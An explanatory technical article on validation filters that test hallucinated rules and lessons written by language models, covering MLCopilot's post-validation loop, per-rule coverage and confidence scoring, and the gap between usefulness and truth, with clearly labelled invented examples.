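# Validation filters for hallucinated knowledge generated by language models: how they work and where they fail

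## What a validation filter tests

Large language models can write general statements for later use, such as a rule for handling some kind of request, a lesson from a failed attempt, or a fact about a product or a person. Developers put these statements into the model's prompt, store them in a memory for later tasks, or add them to the training data for the next model. Some of the statements are false. A validation filter tests each statement on data that was not used to write it, then keeps or discards the statement based on the result. A statement that has not yet passed is called a candidate statement.

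A candidate lesson can look reasonable and still make an agent fail. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes a system that collects lessons from the past runs of an agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code. Many separate runs had produced the same advice on fetching a long list page by page: "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned". The advice is correct if the agent knows the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 items, but the service returned 5 by default, so the agent mistook the first page for the last and never fetched the rest. It failed a task that it had solved without the advice, then solved it again after the researchers reworded the guideline by hand. The lesson's recurrence was evidence that it applied widely, not that it was correct, though the researchers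 had expected a lesson that many runs reached independently to be safe to trust.

### Why models write false statements

Some causes of hallucination lie in how developers train language models. Models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. Grammar and spelling patterns recur there constantly, whereas many facts, such as a private person's birthday, appear once or never. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound for a simplified version of this situation: after the first stage of training, the rate of false statements about such facts is at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, we should expect errors on at least about a fifth of birthdays, even when the text contains no mistakes. Later stages of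 training reduce these errors, but developers mostly compare models by accuracy, which gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance.

For rules and lessons, a more important cause is probably that the summary claims more than the evidence supports. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models from 2023 to early 2025 with the scientific texts they summarised. It looked for three changes: a finding about a particular sample restated as a claim about a whole category, a past-tense result put in the present tense, and a description turned into a recommendation. For medical articles that also had expert summaries, the odds of such a broad generalisation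 were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds overall, although the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

Newer models still overgeneralize when they write notes for themselves. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), while an agent was doing a minor chore, users told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent then wrote a note for later sessions. Across five recent Claude models, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the instruction they recorded.

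A model can also misread what happened. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a changed reservation with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent attributes the failure to the order of its steps. It stores the advice to reorder them and try again, which still recommends the forbidden payment. Human labellers reviewed an unfiltered pool of lessons that 2026-era models had written from retail customer-service tasks, and judged 20% of them incorrect.

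Learning only from successes is not safe either. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that up to 55% of the sentences in reasoning that ended in a correct answer were hallucinations. A lesson can also be true where the agent learned it but false where the agent applies it. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces false memories to accidental correlations in past experience, changed environments and conflicts with newer knowledge. Its example of a changed environment is a driving system that stores its experience in the United States and then operates in the United Kingdom.

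### Contradicted and unsupported statements

Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) audited recent papers on hallucination and found that only 35% defined it as a confident incorrect response. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses the term for false, self-contradictory and fabricated content. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone who measures hallucination should first name the reference, such as a knowledge base or a source text, against which a statement counts as wrong. For a validation filter, the natural reference is the material the model had to summarise, together with the facts. Here, a hallucinated statement is a candidate statement that is false or unsupported by the data it was meant to summarise.

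A statement can meet one half of this definition but not the other. A summary may faithfully repeat an error in its source, or add something true that the source never mentions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for conflict with what the model had access to and treats factual error as a separate problem. The wider definition suits a filter better, because a developer who stores a rule wants to know about both defects.

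Statements also fail their source in two ways, by contradicting it or by lacking support in it. If a shop's records put the return period at 30 days, "Customers have 60 days to return goods" contradicts them. If the records contain no ages, "Customers who return shoes are mostly under thirty" is unsupported but not contradicted. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their argument, gives an example of each from ordinary chatbot use. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the word in the question has only one. Asked for the birthday of one of the researchers, it gave three different wrong dates, which nothing in the question could confirm or refute.

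*MemGuard* (2026) divides unsupported memory entries into those with no basis at all, such as "User is a senior PM at Google", and those that exaggerate a real remark, such as "User has anxiety disorder". Detecting either kind requires comparing the entry with its source. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) automates this with a classifier that compares each entry with the turn of dialogue it came from and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Only entailed entries pass directly. Contradictions are comparatively easy to handle because the source already provides evidence against the entry. A neutral label means the source neither supports nor contradicts the entry, so checking whether it is true requires new data.

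### Training, validation and test sets

Machine learning practitioners usually get this fresh data by dividing the available examples into three sets before they start. The model writes its candidate statements from the training set. The filter then accepts or rejects those candidates using the validation set, which the model doesn't see while writing. The test set is used only once, after all selection is over, to measure the result.

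No example should appear in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. A statement based on some data will tend to fit that data, whether or not it holds elsewhere. If seven of the eight late deliveries in the training set happened to go to Leeds, a model may well write "orders to Leeds arrive late", and a check on the same deliveries will confirm it. Only deliveries that the model has not seen can show that the pattern was an accident. Validation and test data should be separate because, out of fifty candidates, the one with the highest validation score is likely to be both good and lucky, so its score overstates how well it will do later. Its score on a test set that was not used to make any choices does not have this bias.

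Results from Zhu and colleagues give some idea of how much it matters to test lessons on tasks other than the ones they came from. In their main experiments, an agent repeated the same customer-service tasks from which the system had drawn its lessons. Lessons that the agent wrote by reflecting on its own runs raised average success from 76.4% to 77.7%. When the researchers drew the lessons from half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, the average was 76.5%, so the gain almost disappeared. Their own method, which adds a review by several models, kept more of its advantage, averaging 86.6% on repeated tasks and 85.1% on held-out ones. Halving the tasks also leaves less experience to learn from, so overlap may not explain the whole drop.

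Keeping the three sets separate is hard, partly because data is scarce. Jayaram and colleagues used both their training and their development examples to generate lessons, so they had no separate data for choosing between configurations and compared up to five per model on the test tasks themselves. They acknowledge this, and next to each best result they report the result of giving the agent every guideline, a rule they had fixed beforehand. Items with different identifiers can still overlap in content. *VeriPhy* (2026), which tests lessons for finding flaws in generated video, removed every held-out clip that shared an identifier with a clip used to produce the lessons, as well as every clip whose prompt restated the prompt of one of those clips, which left 306 clips for the evaluation.

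### Usefulness and truth

Once the data is in order, a developer still has to decide what to measure on it. One option is usefulness: run a model on the validation tasks with and without the candidate statement, and compare its task scores, meaning how well it does on those tasks. The other is truth: have people label the statement true or false, or compare it with records that settle the matter. (Many candidates are instructions, and "check the order date first" is strictly neither true nor false. What people judge in such cases is whether the advice is correct for the situations it covers.)

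Measuring whether a statement is useful on a validation set does not establish whether it is true. Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refunds, and the model has written the candidate statement "Refunds on orders over $100 need a manager's approval." The validation set contains 100 refund requests. Without the rule, the assistant pays every refund at once; with it, the assistant follows the rule exactly. The rule's truth depends only on the shop's policy, but its usefulness also depends on which requests are in the set.

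| The shop's actual policy | The validation requests | Correct without the rule | Correct with the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders over $100 need approval | 12 are over $100 | 88 | 100 | True and useful |
| Orders over $100 need approval | None is over $100 | 100 | 100 | True and useless |
| Electronics need approval at any price | 12 are for electronics, and these are the only orders over $100 | 88 | 100 | False and useful |
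| Orders over $500 need approval | 12 are between $100 and $500, none above | 100 | 88 | False and useless (here, harmful) |

The true, useful rule and the false, useful one have identical scores, so no acceptance rule that uses only the score can separate them. Adding a request for a refund on a $40 pair of headphones would help more than adding a thousand requests of the same sort, which would not help at all, because price and product would no longer coincide. In the second row, a filter for usefulness would instead reject a correct rule because that rule made no difference on the validation set.

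Text can be useful to a language model even when it is largely inaccurate. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe molecules, then added the descriptions to prompts that asked about the molecules' properties. Most of the descriptions were largely inaccurate by an automatic measure. Predictions were scored by the chance of ranking a molecule with the property above one without it, so random guessing would score 50%. With descriptions by GPT-4o, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, rose from 41.7% to 55.9%, while that of its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, fell from 61.2% to 52.3%. Whether a statement is useful therefore depends partly on the model that uses it, and a filter that uses one model as its judge may select badly for another. The gain calls for some caution, since Llama-3.1-8B started below chance and accurate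 descriptions from a chemical database raised its score to 64.1%.

A false statement should usually hurt performance. Zhu and colleagues selected held-out tasks for which an agent's memory retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. Over 60 runs in each condition, the agent succeeded in 40% with the wrong lesson, 55% with the lesson removed and 65% with it corrected. A usefulness test on tasks like these could have caught the error. However, the researchers chose these tasks because the agent retrieved the wrong lesson for them, and a validation set might not include any such tasks.

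### Self-checks, retrieval and the filtering loop

Two common safeguards resemble a validation filter but use different evidence. In a self-check, a model judges whether its own statement is correct. In a retrieval check, a program compares the statement with documents it has looked up. Neither check tests what happens when a model uses the statement on new tasks, or compares the judge's verdicts with human-labelled answers.

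*Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (Kou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoDoc, a system that writes software documentation from Stack Overflow posts and includes a self-check of this kind. GPT-4o extracts pieces of information from each post, then answers yes or no to whether each piece could be drawn from that post. In the finished documents for ten programming interfaces, 96% of the information was correct with the check and 92.3% without it. Most of what the check removed was absent from the post but not factually wrong. In the full evaluation, 38 errors remained. Five repeated a mistake in the post, which a comparison with the post cannot reveal; 14 came from misreading a correct post; and 19 had no source. Some of these 19 probably arose after the check, because a later summarising step filled thin sections from the model's memory.

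Checks by models also discard good material. Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models answer every question twice and abstain when it judged its two answers inconsistent, which reduced both wrong and correct answers. In Zhu and colleagues' system, reviewing models raised the share of correct lessons from 80% to 96.5% but rejected 18% of the correct ones. These models read records of past runs and did not rerun any task with the lesson in place.

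A validation filter reruns the tasks, usually in a loop. A model writes a candidate statement from the training examples, and a program measures the task score on the validation set with that candidate in the prompt. The candidate stays if it meets an acceptance rule, such as exceeding the best score so far. The loop repeats until new candidates stop improving the score, as in MLCopilot, an early system that wrote advice for machine-learning experiments. Filters for factual claims use a threshold instead of the task score, and their builders set it using claims that people have labelled true or false.

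## Build the loop that generates and tests statements

*MLCopilot* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a good system to start with, because the paper includes pseudocode for the loop and the guidelines that passed its test. The system uses a language model to recommend settings for machine-learning experiments, such as the learning rate, which controls how far a program corrects itself after each batch of examples. People usually find good values by trial and error. MLCopilot instead gives a language model records of past experiments and asks it for general guidelines. Because the model can hallucinate, a step called post-validation tests each set of guidelines on held-out tasks. The main model was GPT-3.5, from 2022, so the scores below are out of date, but the loop would run with any model.

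### From past experiments to guidelines

MLCopilot begins with a table of past experiments. Each row names a task, the settings someone tried on it and the result. A task is a learning problem, such as sorting the 1,000 records in the credit-g dataset into two classes. The system rewrites the rows in plain English. It also replaces each numerical setting with one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", because language models of the time handled numbers badly. The rewritten rows form the experience pool. One entry for credit-g lists settings for the support vector machine, a common method for sorting items into classes, and reads "cost is medium. gamma is small. kernel is radial." The kernel determines what shapes the boundary between the classes can take.

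The model then reads a sample of the pool and writes guidelines. One set that passed post-validation covers support vector machines. It recommends a larger cost and a smaller gamma for datasets with many numeric features, and the reverse for datasets with few. It also recommends a linear kernel for datasets with many categorical features (ones with values such as "married" or "single") and a polynomial kernel for datasets with few. When a user describes a new task, the system prompts the model with the guidelines and the best settings for the most similar past tasks, and the model recommends three configurations.

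A GPT-3.5 prompt had room for only about ten entries from the pool, so each set of guidelines generalised from a small sample. Zhang and colleagues cite this limit as a reason for adding post-validation.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

The loop's inputs are the past records, a list of questions, the validation tasks, a maximum number of rounds and a patience value. It runs as follows.

1. Convert all the past records into the experience pool. Set the best score so far to minus infinity and the count of failures to zero.
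2. Draw a random sample of experiences from the pool.
3. Draw a question at random from the list. One of them asks what patterns connect the characteristics of a dataset with its best settings.
4. Draw a temperature at random between 0 and 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. At 0 the model takes the likeliest word each time.
5. Give the model the sample and the question at that temperature. Its answer is the candidate, which in MLCopilot is a whole list of guidelines.
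6. Give the model the candidate and the same sample, now at temperature 0, and ask it to recommend settings for the validation tasks.
7. Try the recommended settings and compute a score.
8. If the score is higher than the best so far, keep the candidate in place of the previous one, record its score as the new best and reset the count of failures to zero.
9. Otherwise, add one to the count. If it now exceeds the patience, stop.
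10. Return to step 2 unless the maximum number of rounds is over. At the end, output the candidate that the loop kept last.

Since any score is higher than minus infinity, the first candidate always passes, and the loop always returns something. It never checks whether the guidelines work better than having none. A developer can fix this by solving the validation tasks once without guidelines and using that score as the starting value.

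The loop also doesn't learn from its failures. Zhang and colleagues describe adjusting the generation settings when a candidate is invalid, but the algorithm makes these adjustments at random and gives the model no information about what was wrong with the previous attempt. In effect, the procedure samples several candidates and keeps the best one. Its advantages are that it is simple and that a bad candidate cannot affect the next one.

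A subtler problem is that the loop reuses the sample from step 2 in step 6, so the score depends on both the guidelines and the examples beside them, although the loop keeps only the guidelines. Mediocre guidelines could win because their sample happened to suit the validation tasks. In real use, the system would pair those guidelines with different examples, chosen for their similarity to the user's task. Choosing the examples for each validation task the same way, and giving every candidate the same ones, would be fairer.

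### An invented run of eight candidates

Suppose a developer runs the loop for support vector machines with four validation datasets and a patience of 3. The score is the average over the four datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model would score 73.0 without guidelines, but the loop doesn't measure this.

| Candidate | Score | Best so far | Failures in a row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 0 | Kept |
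| 2 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 1 | Discarded |
| 3 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 | Kept, replaces candidate 1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 0 | Kept, replaces candidate 3 |
| 5 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 1 | Discarded, because a tie is not an improvement |
| 6 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 2 | Discarded |
| 7 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 3 | Discarded |
| 8 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 4 | Discarded, and the loop stops |

The loop returns candidate 4. It stops at the fourth failure in a row because the count has to exceed the patience. With a patience of 0, it would have stopped after candidate 2 and returned candidate 1, which is worse than using no guidelines.

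Candidate 7's average over four datasets was half a point below the winner's. That gap equals two points on one dataset, so slightly better luck on a single dataset would have changed the winner. The table doesn't show which of the two texts contains more true statements.

### How few tasks decide the outcome

Zhang and colleagues used three benchmarks, each with recorded results for many settings. They held out 10% of the past tasks for validation, which is a normal proportion, but each task is an entire dataset or training problem, and they did not have many.

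HPO-B covers 16 search spaces, each the set of possible settings for a standard method such as the support vector machine. *HPO-B* (Pineda Arango, Wistuba and colleagues, 2021) lists between 20 and 60 training datasets for each space. PD1 consists of 24 neural-network training problems from *Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Dahl and colleagues, 2021). HyperFD, the smallest of the three, comes from *Privacy-preserving Online AutoML for Domain-Specific Face Detection* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and has 12 collections of images in which a program must find faces. For PD1 and HyperFD, Zhang and colleagues left out one problem at a time as the test and wrote guidelines from the others.

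| Benchmark | Past tasks behind each text | 10% of them | Texts kept in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPO-B | 20 to 60 | 2 to 6 | 16 |
| PD1 | about 22 | about 2 | 13 |
| HyperFD | 11 | about 1 | 12 |

If the 10% applies to each text separately, the choice of which guidelines to keep on HyperFD depended on a single face dataset. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that this is risky. They tried the top few settings for one face dataset, WIDER-Face, on the others. On average, about a quarter of all possible settings did better than the best of these, and on a dataset of anime faces more than 85% did. A guideline is more flexible than a fixed list of settings, but it may still do best on a single dataset because of that dataset's peculiarities.

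Long computing times are a reason to keep validation sets this small. Wang and colleagues spent roughly 12,000 machine-days on about 50,000 training runs for PD1, or nearly six hours per run. Training a network for every recommendation was impractical for Zhang and colleagues, so they built another model to predict the results. MLCopilot's scores on PD1 are therefore predictions. A developer whose validation tasks take seconds, such as refund requests, can hold out far more than two tasks.

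Zhang and colleagues don't give the maximum number of rounds, the patience, or the number of validation tasks. HPO-B comes with its own validation split of two to seven datasets per search space, but they don't say whether they used it. More importantly, they don't say whether they kept the validation tasks out of the experience pool. Algorithm 1 puts all past records into the pool and never removes any. Taken literally, it gives the model access to the best settings for a validation task both when it writes the guidelines and when it solves that task. PD1 also contains near-duplicate tasks, which share a network and a dataset and differ only in batch size. The researchers avoided splitting such pairs between the training and test tasks, but they mention no such rule for validation.

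### How much post-validation raised the scores

Zhang and colleagues tested what each part of MLCopilot contributed by removing parts and measuring again (an ablation). The table gives the results for the model's first recommendation on new tasks, with the spread over at least five runs.

| Version | HPO-B (0 to 100, higher is better) | PD1 (−2 to 2, higher is better) | HyperFD (rank from 1 to 216, lower is better) |
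|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 76.21 ± 0.16 | 1.36 ± 0.09 | 63.20 ± 3.55 |
| Guidelines without post-validation | 78.34 ± 0.71 | 1.44 ± 0.05 | 62.41 ± 3.66 |
| Guidelines with post-validation | 81.59 ± 0.94 | 1.48 ± 0.06 | 59.74 ± 1.89 |

Post-validation improved the average on all three benchmarks, but the improvement is clear only on HPO-B. The gain there was 3.25 points, which is much larger than the spread with or without post-validation and more than half of the total benefit of having guidelines. On PD1, the gain of 0.04 was smaller than both spreads. On HyperFD, the average rank improved by 2.67 places, but the spread without post-validation was 3.66, and the two ranges overlap. HPO-B also has the most validation tasks, which fits the idea that a filter needs enough of them to work, but three benchmarks that differ in many other ways are not enough to establish this.

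Even these spreads may be too narrow. The researchers published one final text for each set of training tasks, so the repeated runs probably shared it. In that case, the spread reflects only how much the recommendations vary with a fixed text, and leaves out how much the score would change if the loop were rerun and a different text won.

In another comparison from the same paper, the guidelines seem to have added nothing on HPO-B. GPT-3.5 scored 78.93 when the prompt contained randomly chosen past tasks and no guidelines, while MLCopilot scored 78.00, with a spread of 2.82, using randomly chosen past tasks and its guidelines. On PD1, the score was much higher with guidelines (1.37) than without them (0.43). The two systems may differ in other ways, which makes both results hard to interpret.

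The ablation cannot show why post-validation improved the score on HPO-B. The version without post-validation presumably used a single candidate text, whereas the full version used the best of several. Picking the best text can raise the score because that text has fewer false statements, because it is more specific, or because its wording suits the model.

### False and empty guidelines that passed

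Zhang and colleagues say that post-validation made trivial, vague or hallucinated guidelines much less likely, but that some still survived. They base this on reading the texts and don't report how many statements were false with or without the filter, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

Their example of a vague survivor comes from the guidelines for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. It reads "The size of the dataset can influence the configuration of eta", where eta is the learning rate. This is probably true, but it gives no direction, so nobody can act on it. One of the PD1 texts is worse, because each of its four guidelines only recommends choosing a value "appropriate for the size of the dataset and complexity of the model". Such a text can easily survive in a loop that always accepts the first candidate. The researchers cite this vagueness to explain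 why the model still needed past examples in the prompt. With guidelines alone, its average rank on HyperFD was 127.75, worse than the 109.55 of random choice.

Their example of a hallucination comes from the text for UniRef50, a collection of protein sequences. It lists exact settings for three past tasks, and the researchers confirm that the numbers did not come from the examples in the prompt. Three of the twelve numbers are impossible in PD1. For one task, the recommended "power" is 0.01, but Wang and colleagues' search space runs from 0.1 to 2.0. A simple check of the permitted ranges would have caught these three without running any validation tasks. Post-validation may have missed them because the model gives its recommendations as levels such as "low" and "high", so an invented decimal may not change its answer.

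Other surviving guidelines also look false when compared with the benchmarks' documentation. One for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, connects the setting "lambda" with the desired level of regularization (measures that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely). Lambda often has that meaning elsewhere, but in PD1 it is the fraction of training over which the learning rate falls. The model seems to have used the name's usual meaning.

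Two of the PD1 texts also give conflicting advice about momentum, a setting that makes each correction continue partly in the direction of earlier ones. The text for CIFAR-100 recommends lower momentum for larger datasets, while the text for CIFAR-10 recommends higher momentum for large and complex ones. Both texts summarise nearly the same past tasks, so the two recommendations can hardly both be right as general rules, yet each text was selected as the best in its own loop.

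The guidelines for support vector machines can be checked against two sample prompts that Zhang and colleagues print, which show the three best configurations for each of six datasets. Five of the datasets have only one or two categorical features, so the guidelines would suggest a polynomial kernel, but all 15 configurations use a linear or radial one. The sixth, credit-g, has 14 categorical features, which should favour a linear kernel, but all three of its configurations are radial. The kernel rules therefore fail on all six datasets, although six out of about fifty are too few to refute a tendency. A false rule like this may do little damage in MLCopilot, because the prompt also contains good settings for similar tasks, which the model can follow instead. The error would then have little effect on the validation score.

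### One survivor, judged as a whole

MLCopilot keeps one text for each search space or set of training tasks and discards the others. This keeps the prompt short and avoids the need to reconcile contradictory texts, but it also discards any true guideline in a losing candidate. In the invented run, candidate 7 might contain the only correct rule about kernels, and the loop would discard it because the candidate scored half a point lower.

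*Strategy Accumulation and Guided Execution for Automated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SAGE, a more recent system for a similar job that keeps more information. SAGE draws lessons from past attempts to adapt language models to particular tasks. It compares completed runs, gives each general insight a confidence score, and checks whether the conditions for an insight hold before applying it to a new task. On nine unseen tasks, the improvement over the baseline was on average 12.4 percentage points larger with this store of experience than without it. This is good evidence that such lessons can be useful, but like MLCopilot's ablation, it measures task performance, not how many of the stored insights are true.

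MLCopilot also gives each text a single score, however many guidelines it contains. One PD1 text, for the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, recommends high values of power and/or lambda so that the learning rate falls slowly. By Wang and colleagues' formula, this advice is right about lambda but wrong about power. Leaving aside a small minimum value, the learning rate after a fraction x of the decay period is its initial value times (1 − x)^p, where p is the power. Halfway through, a power of 0.5 leaves about 71% of the initial rate and a power of 2 leaves 25%, so a higher power makes the rate fall faster. A higher lambda slows the fall because it lengthens the decay period. The true and false advice are in the same sentence, which is one of seven guidelines in the text. The false advice passes with the rest because a score for the whole text can't be used to tell which part helped.

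## Score each statement separately

Suppose a model writes ten rules and a developer tests them together. Nine are true, and each lets an assistant solve two more tasks. The tenth is false and makes the assistant fail three tasks it used to solve. The assistant solves 15 more tasks overall, so the whole set passes, including the false rule. The credit problem is how to divide such a gain among the statements.

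MLCopilot's whole-text scoring has this problem, and so do much newer systems. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, studied three programs that rewrite an agent's instructions and keep an edit if the agent then solves more of a small set of tasks. An edit usually added several rules but received only one score. Instructions for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash grew by 37 rules on average, and in one case by 105. Across sixteen rewritten sets of instructions for two models, success on new tasks was only 0.1 points higher than with the original text. Some of the added rules may have been useful, but the programs could not identify which ones.

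### Coverage and confidence

Hypotheses-to-Theories, a method from Google, gives each rule its own score. Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, tested it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mainly on two kinds of puzzle. In CLUTRR, the model reads a chain of family relations, such as "mother, son, sister, grandmother", and must work out how the last person is related to the first. In the arithmetic puzzles, it adds numbers in base 16, 11 or 9, where many familiar sums are wrong. Base 16 uses the letters A to F as digits for ten to fifteen, and "10" means sixteen.

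The puzzles don't come with rules. Instead, the prompt contains five worked solutions that state a rule at every step, such as "brother's son is nephew", and the model imitates them as it solves the training questions. A program extracts the rules from these solutions and keeps two counts for each one: how often it occurred, and how often the final answer was correct when it did. The number of occurrences is the rule's coverage. Its confidence is the share of those occurrences with a correct final answer:

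confidence = occurrences with a correct final answer / all occurrences

Rules that reach a minimum of both enter a library. For new questions, the prompt contains the library and an instruction to look up rules instead of inventing them. Even GPT-4 had trouble finding the right rule in a long list, so the researchers grouped similar rules under tags. Grouping raised its accuracy on arithmetic to 78.4%, from 72.5% with a sorted list.

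The scores come from the training questions that produced the rules, so this is not strictly a validation filter. The researchers used 2,000 training questions per puzzle, repeating questions where they had fewer. They used validation data only to choose the minimum coverage from three values and the minimum confidence from five. For GPT-4, the best minimum coverage was 2 on both kinds of puzzle. The best minimum confidence was 0.7 for family relations, 0.5 for base 16, and 0.3 for base 11 and base 9.

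The model states its rules before the program compares its answer with the correct one, so it cannot fit a rule to an answer it has seen. This makes it less risky to score rules on the training questions. A minimum coverage of 2 prevents a rule from passing because of one lucky solution.

In another benchmark, List Functions, the model does see answers when it writes a rule, because it infers the rule from pairs of input and output lists. The researchers therefore held out 8 of the 16 training pairs and scored the rules on those. The minimums that worked best were a coverage of 1 and a confidence of 0.1, which let almost every rule through. But the prompt also listed each rule's confidence, so the model could give more weight to "return the third element" (1.0) than to "select the middle element" (0.25).

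### A false rule that rides along

Suppose a model answers 100 additions in base 16 and gets 80 right. The minimums are a coverage of 2 and a confidence of 50%, as they were for GPT-4. These are the counts for three of its rules:

| Rule | True or false | Coverage | Correct final answers | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 8 = 11 | True | 10 | 9 | 90% | Enters the library |
| 9 + 8 = 17 | False (a decimal sum) | 4 | 0 | 0% | Rejected |
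| F stands for 16 | False (F is 15) | 100 | 80 | 80% | Enters the library |

The true rule's confidence is below 100% because the model once made a mistake in another step. Every answer that uses the decimal sum is wrong. The model writes the false rule "F stands for 16" at the top of each solution but never uses it, so the rule appears alongside true ones in correct solutions. The rule's confidence therefore equals the model's overall accuracy.

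A higher minimum would not reliably solve this, because a true rule's confidence depends on the steps around it. If the model gets each of the other steps right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, a true rule that occurs beside one other step has an expected confidence of 90%. Beside seven other steps, it is 0.9⁷, or 48%. A minimum of 85% would exclude the false rule about F, but also true rules that occur mostly in long questions. The training questions limited this problem because they were short, with two or three family relations or two-digit numbers. Even so, GPT-4 without a library solved only 53% of the two-digit test sums in base 11, which may be why such a low minimum worked best there.

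It would be more informative to compare a rule's confidence with the model's accuracy when the rule is absent. The rule about F is never absent, so someone would have to remove it and run the questions again to make this comparison.

*Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) describes a real case of this kind in a comparison of two systems that learn rules for teams of agents. One agent was given a harmful rule: answer only with an exact quotation from the evidence, and otherwise reply "not mentioned". One system, MASkills, scores each run by itself. The rule was present in every run, including the successful ones, and its estimated value rose from 0.04 to 0.12 over three rounds. The other system, GRSE, compares several runs on the same question. A critic model found that the rule was active in runs where the agent had the right evidence but still answered "not mentioned". The rule's estimated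 value stayed negative, and GRSE removed it in the third round.

Scores similar to coverage and confidence are still in use. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a model that facilitates group tasks using 53 learned rules and cites the ones it applies. For the most influential rules, the researchers report how often the model's turn won when it cited the rule, excluding ties. They use held-out turns, which is better than using training questions, but a bad rule cited alongside good ones would still get credit for their wins.

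### Were the rules in the library true?

Hypotheses-to-Theories classifies by hand the errors GPT-4 made, with and without the library, on 100 test questions from CLUTRR and 100 from base 16.

| Outcome (% of questions) | CLUTRR, no library | CLUTRR, library | Base 16, no library | Base 16, library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 48 | 57 | 73 | 93 |
| Error involving an incorrect rule | 34 | 22 | 22 | 3 |
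| Error in looking up a rule | n/a | 14 | n/a | 0 |
| Other error | 18 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

(The published figures for CLUTRR with the library add up to 97.)

Without the library, incorrect rules were involved in 65% of the errors on CLUTRR and 81% of those on base 16. Adding the library almost eliminated these errors on base 16 but reduced them by only about a third on CLUTRR, where GPT-4 also made 14 errors of a new kind by looking up the wrong rule. Adding a true statement to a prompt doesn't ensure that the model will apply it in the right place.

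For arithmetic, the researchers could also compare the libraries with the exact rules the training questions required. GPT-4's libraries contained more than 85% of these rules in every base, and most of the rules in its libraries were true.

| Library | Rules | True rules, as a share of the library | Needed rules that it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 16 | 413 | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| Base 11 | 220 | 90.5% | 99.5% |
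| Base 9 | 124 | 99.2% | 85.5% |

All six false rules that survived in the base-16 library are correct decimal sums, such as 9 + 7 = 16. To survive, each had to occur in solutions that reached the right answer at least half the time, which is surprising for a false sum. The model probably sometimes wrote down the decimal sum and then converted it before continuing, so the error did no harm. The library also contains the correct version of each rule, such as 9 + 7 = 10. Checking for rules that give different results for the same sum would have flagged all six conflicts without any model calls.

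No such figures exist for family relations, because many of the rules are only sometimes true. For example, the library includes "grandmother's daughter is aunt", although a grandmother's daughter can also be one's mother. A rule like this passes if it usually gives the right answer in the training puzzles. It is a reasonable default for similar puzzles but false as a general statement.

The developers also tested whether the content of the rules mattered, since a list of rules might help merely by showing the model what a rule looks like. They kept the left-hand side of each learned rule and replaced its conclusion with a random one. Without a rule library, GPT-4's accuracy was 50.6% on CLUTRR and 57.4% on arithmetic. The learned rules raised it to 64.3% and 78.4%, while the altered rules lowered it to 9.9% and 23.7%. GPT-4 was clearly using the rules' conclusions, not just their format.

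None of these tests compares the filtered library with everything the model wrote, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from filtering. The choice of minimums hints that filtering helped. The options included a minimum coverage of 1 and a minimum confidence of 0.1, which would have filtered out very little, and stricter settings did better on both CLUTRR and arithmetic.

### Why a correct answer is evidence here

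In these puzzles, the answer normally depends on each rule. In one published solution, GPT-4 without the library generates the false rule "sister's grandmother is great-grandmother", and its final answer is wrong by one generation. A false rule leaves the answer correct only if another error cancels it or later steps ignore or repair it. This happens rarely enough that, over many questions, true rules have much higher confidence than false ones.

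A usefulness test also depends on the model following the rules. With the arithmetic rules that GPT-4 had learned, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%, because it mostly kept adding in decimal. A usefulness test would have scored these largely true rules as almost worthless. When a separate prompt handled each rule, the same rules raised accuracy from 20.5% to 32.2%.

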